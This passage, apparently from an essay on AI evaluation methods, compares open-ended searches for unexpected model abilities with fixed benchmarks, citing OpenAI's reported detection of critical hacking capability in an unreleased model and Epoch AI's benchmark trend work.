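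The results are also hard to compare over time. If a search finds 40 new abilities in one model and 60 in its successor, the successor may be more capable, or the testers may have become better at searching. Even an automated search has this problem, since Lu and colleagues' two scientist models found very different numbers of tasks for the same version of GPT-4o.

Exploration also takes time away from other work. Evaluators often have limited time before a release, and a biology expert who spends a week looking for unexpected abilities has a week less to test for the known risk of biological weapons. More time for testing can solve this, but it takes up the developer's staff time and may delay the model.

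### The case for narrow, fixed tests

OpenAI's recent experience shows how useful it can be to test for a danger that is already on evaluators' lists. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in August 2026, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that further tests confirmed the ability in September. Given suitable tools, the model could discover new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. This finding led to stronger safeguards. Evaluators already knew that hacking was dangerous, so they could concentrate on measuring it well. Epoch AI adds that cybersecurity benchmark results were arguably a clear warning sign even before the Hugging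 Face break-in.

Fixed tests are also the best way to notice a change in the speed of AI progress. Epoch AI uses trends in its index to detect acceleration, and the index depends on results that link one model to another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that many of the same models took a large share of Epoch AI's internal tests. If evaluators invented new tasks for every model, they would lose those links.

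A good fixed test can stay useful for some time. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* argues that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, remained useful for about two years, even though a new kind of reasoning model arrived during that period. GPQA was expensive to make because experts had to review one another's questions and check that they were hard for scientists in other fields.

Open searches and fixed tests work well together because a discovery can become a test. After Claude Mythos Preview broke HAWK, researchers built CryptanalysisBench to measure the same skill in other models. Lu and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by giving all 1,330 of GPT-4o's tasks, unchanged, to a weaker model, Llama 3 8B. Llama did much worse on multi-step problems, but the gap was smaller in creative writing. They recommend using automated discovery to supplement existing safety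 tests, not replace them.
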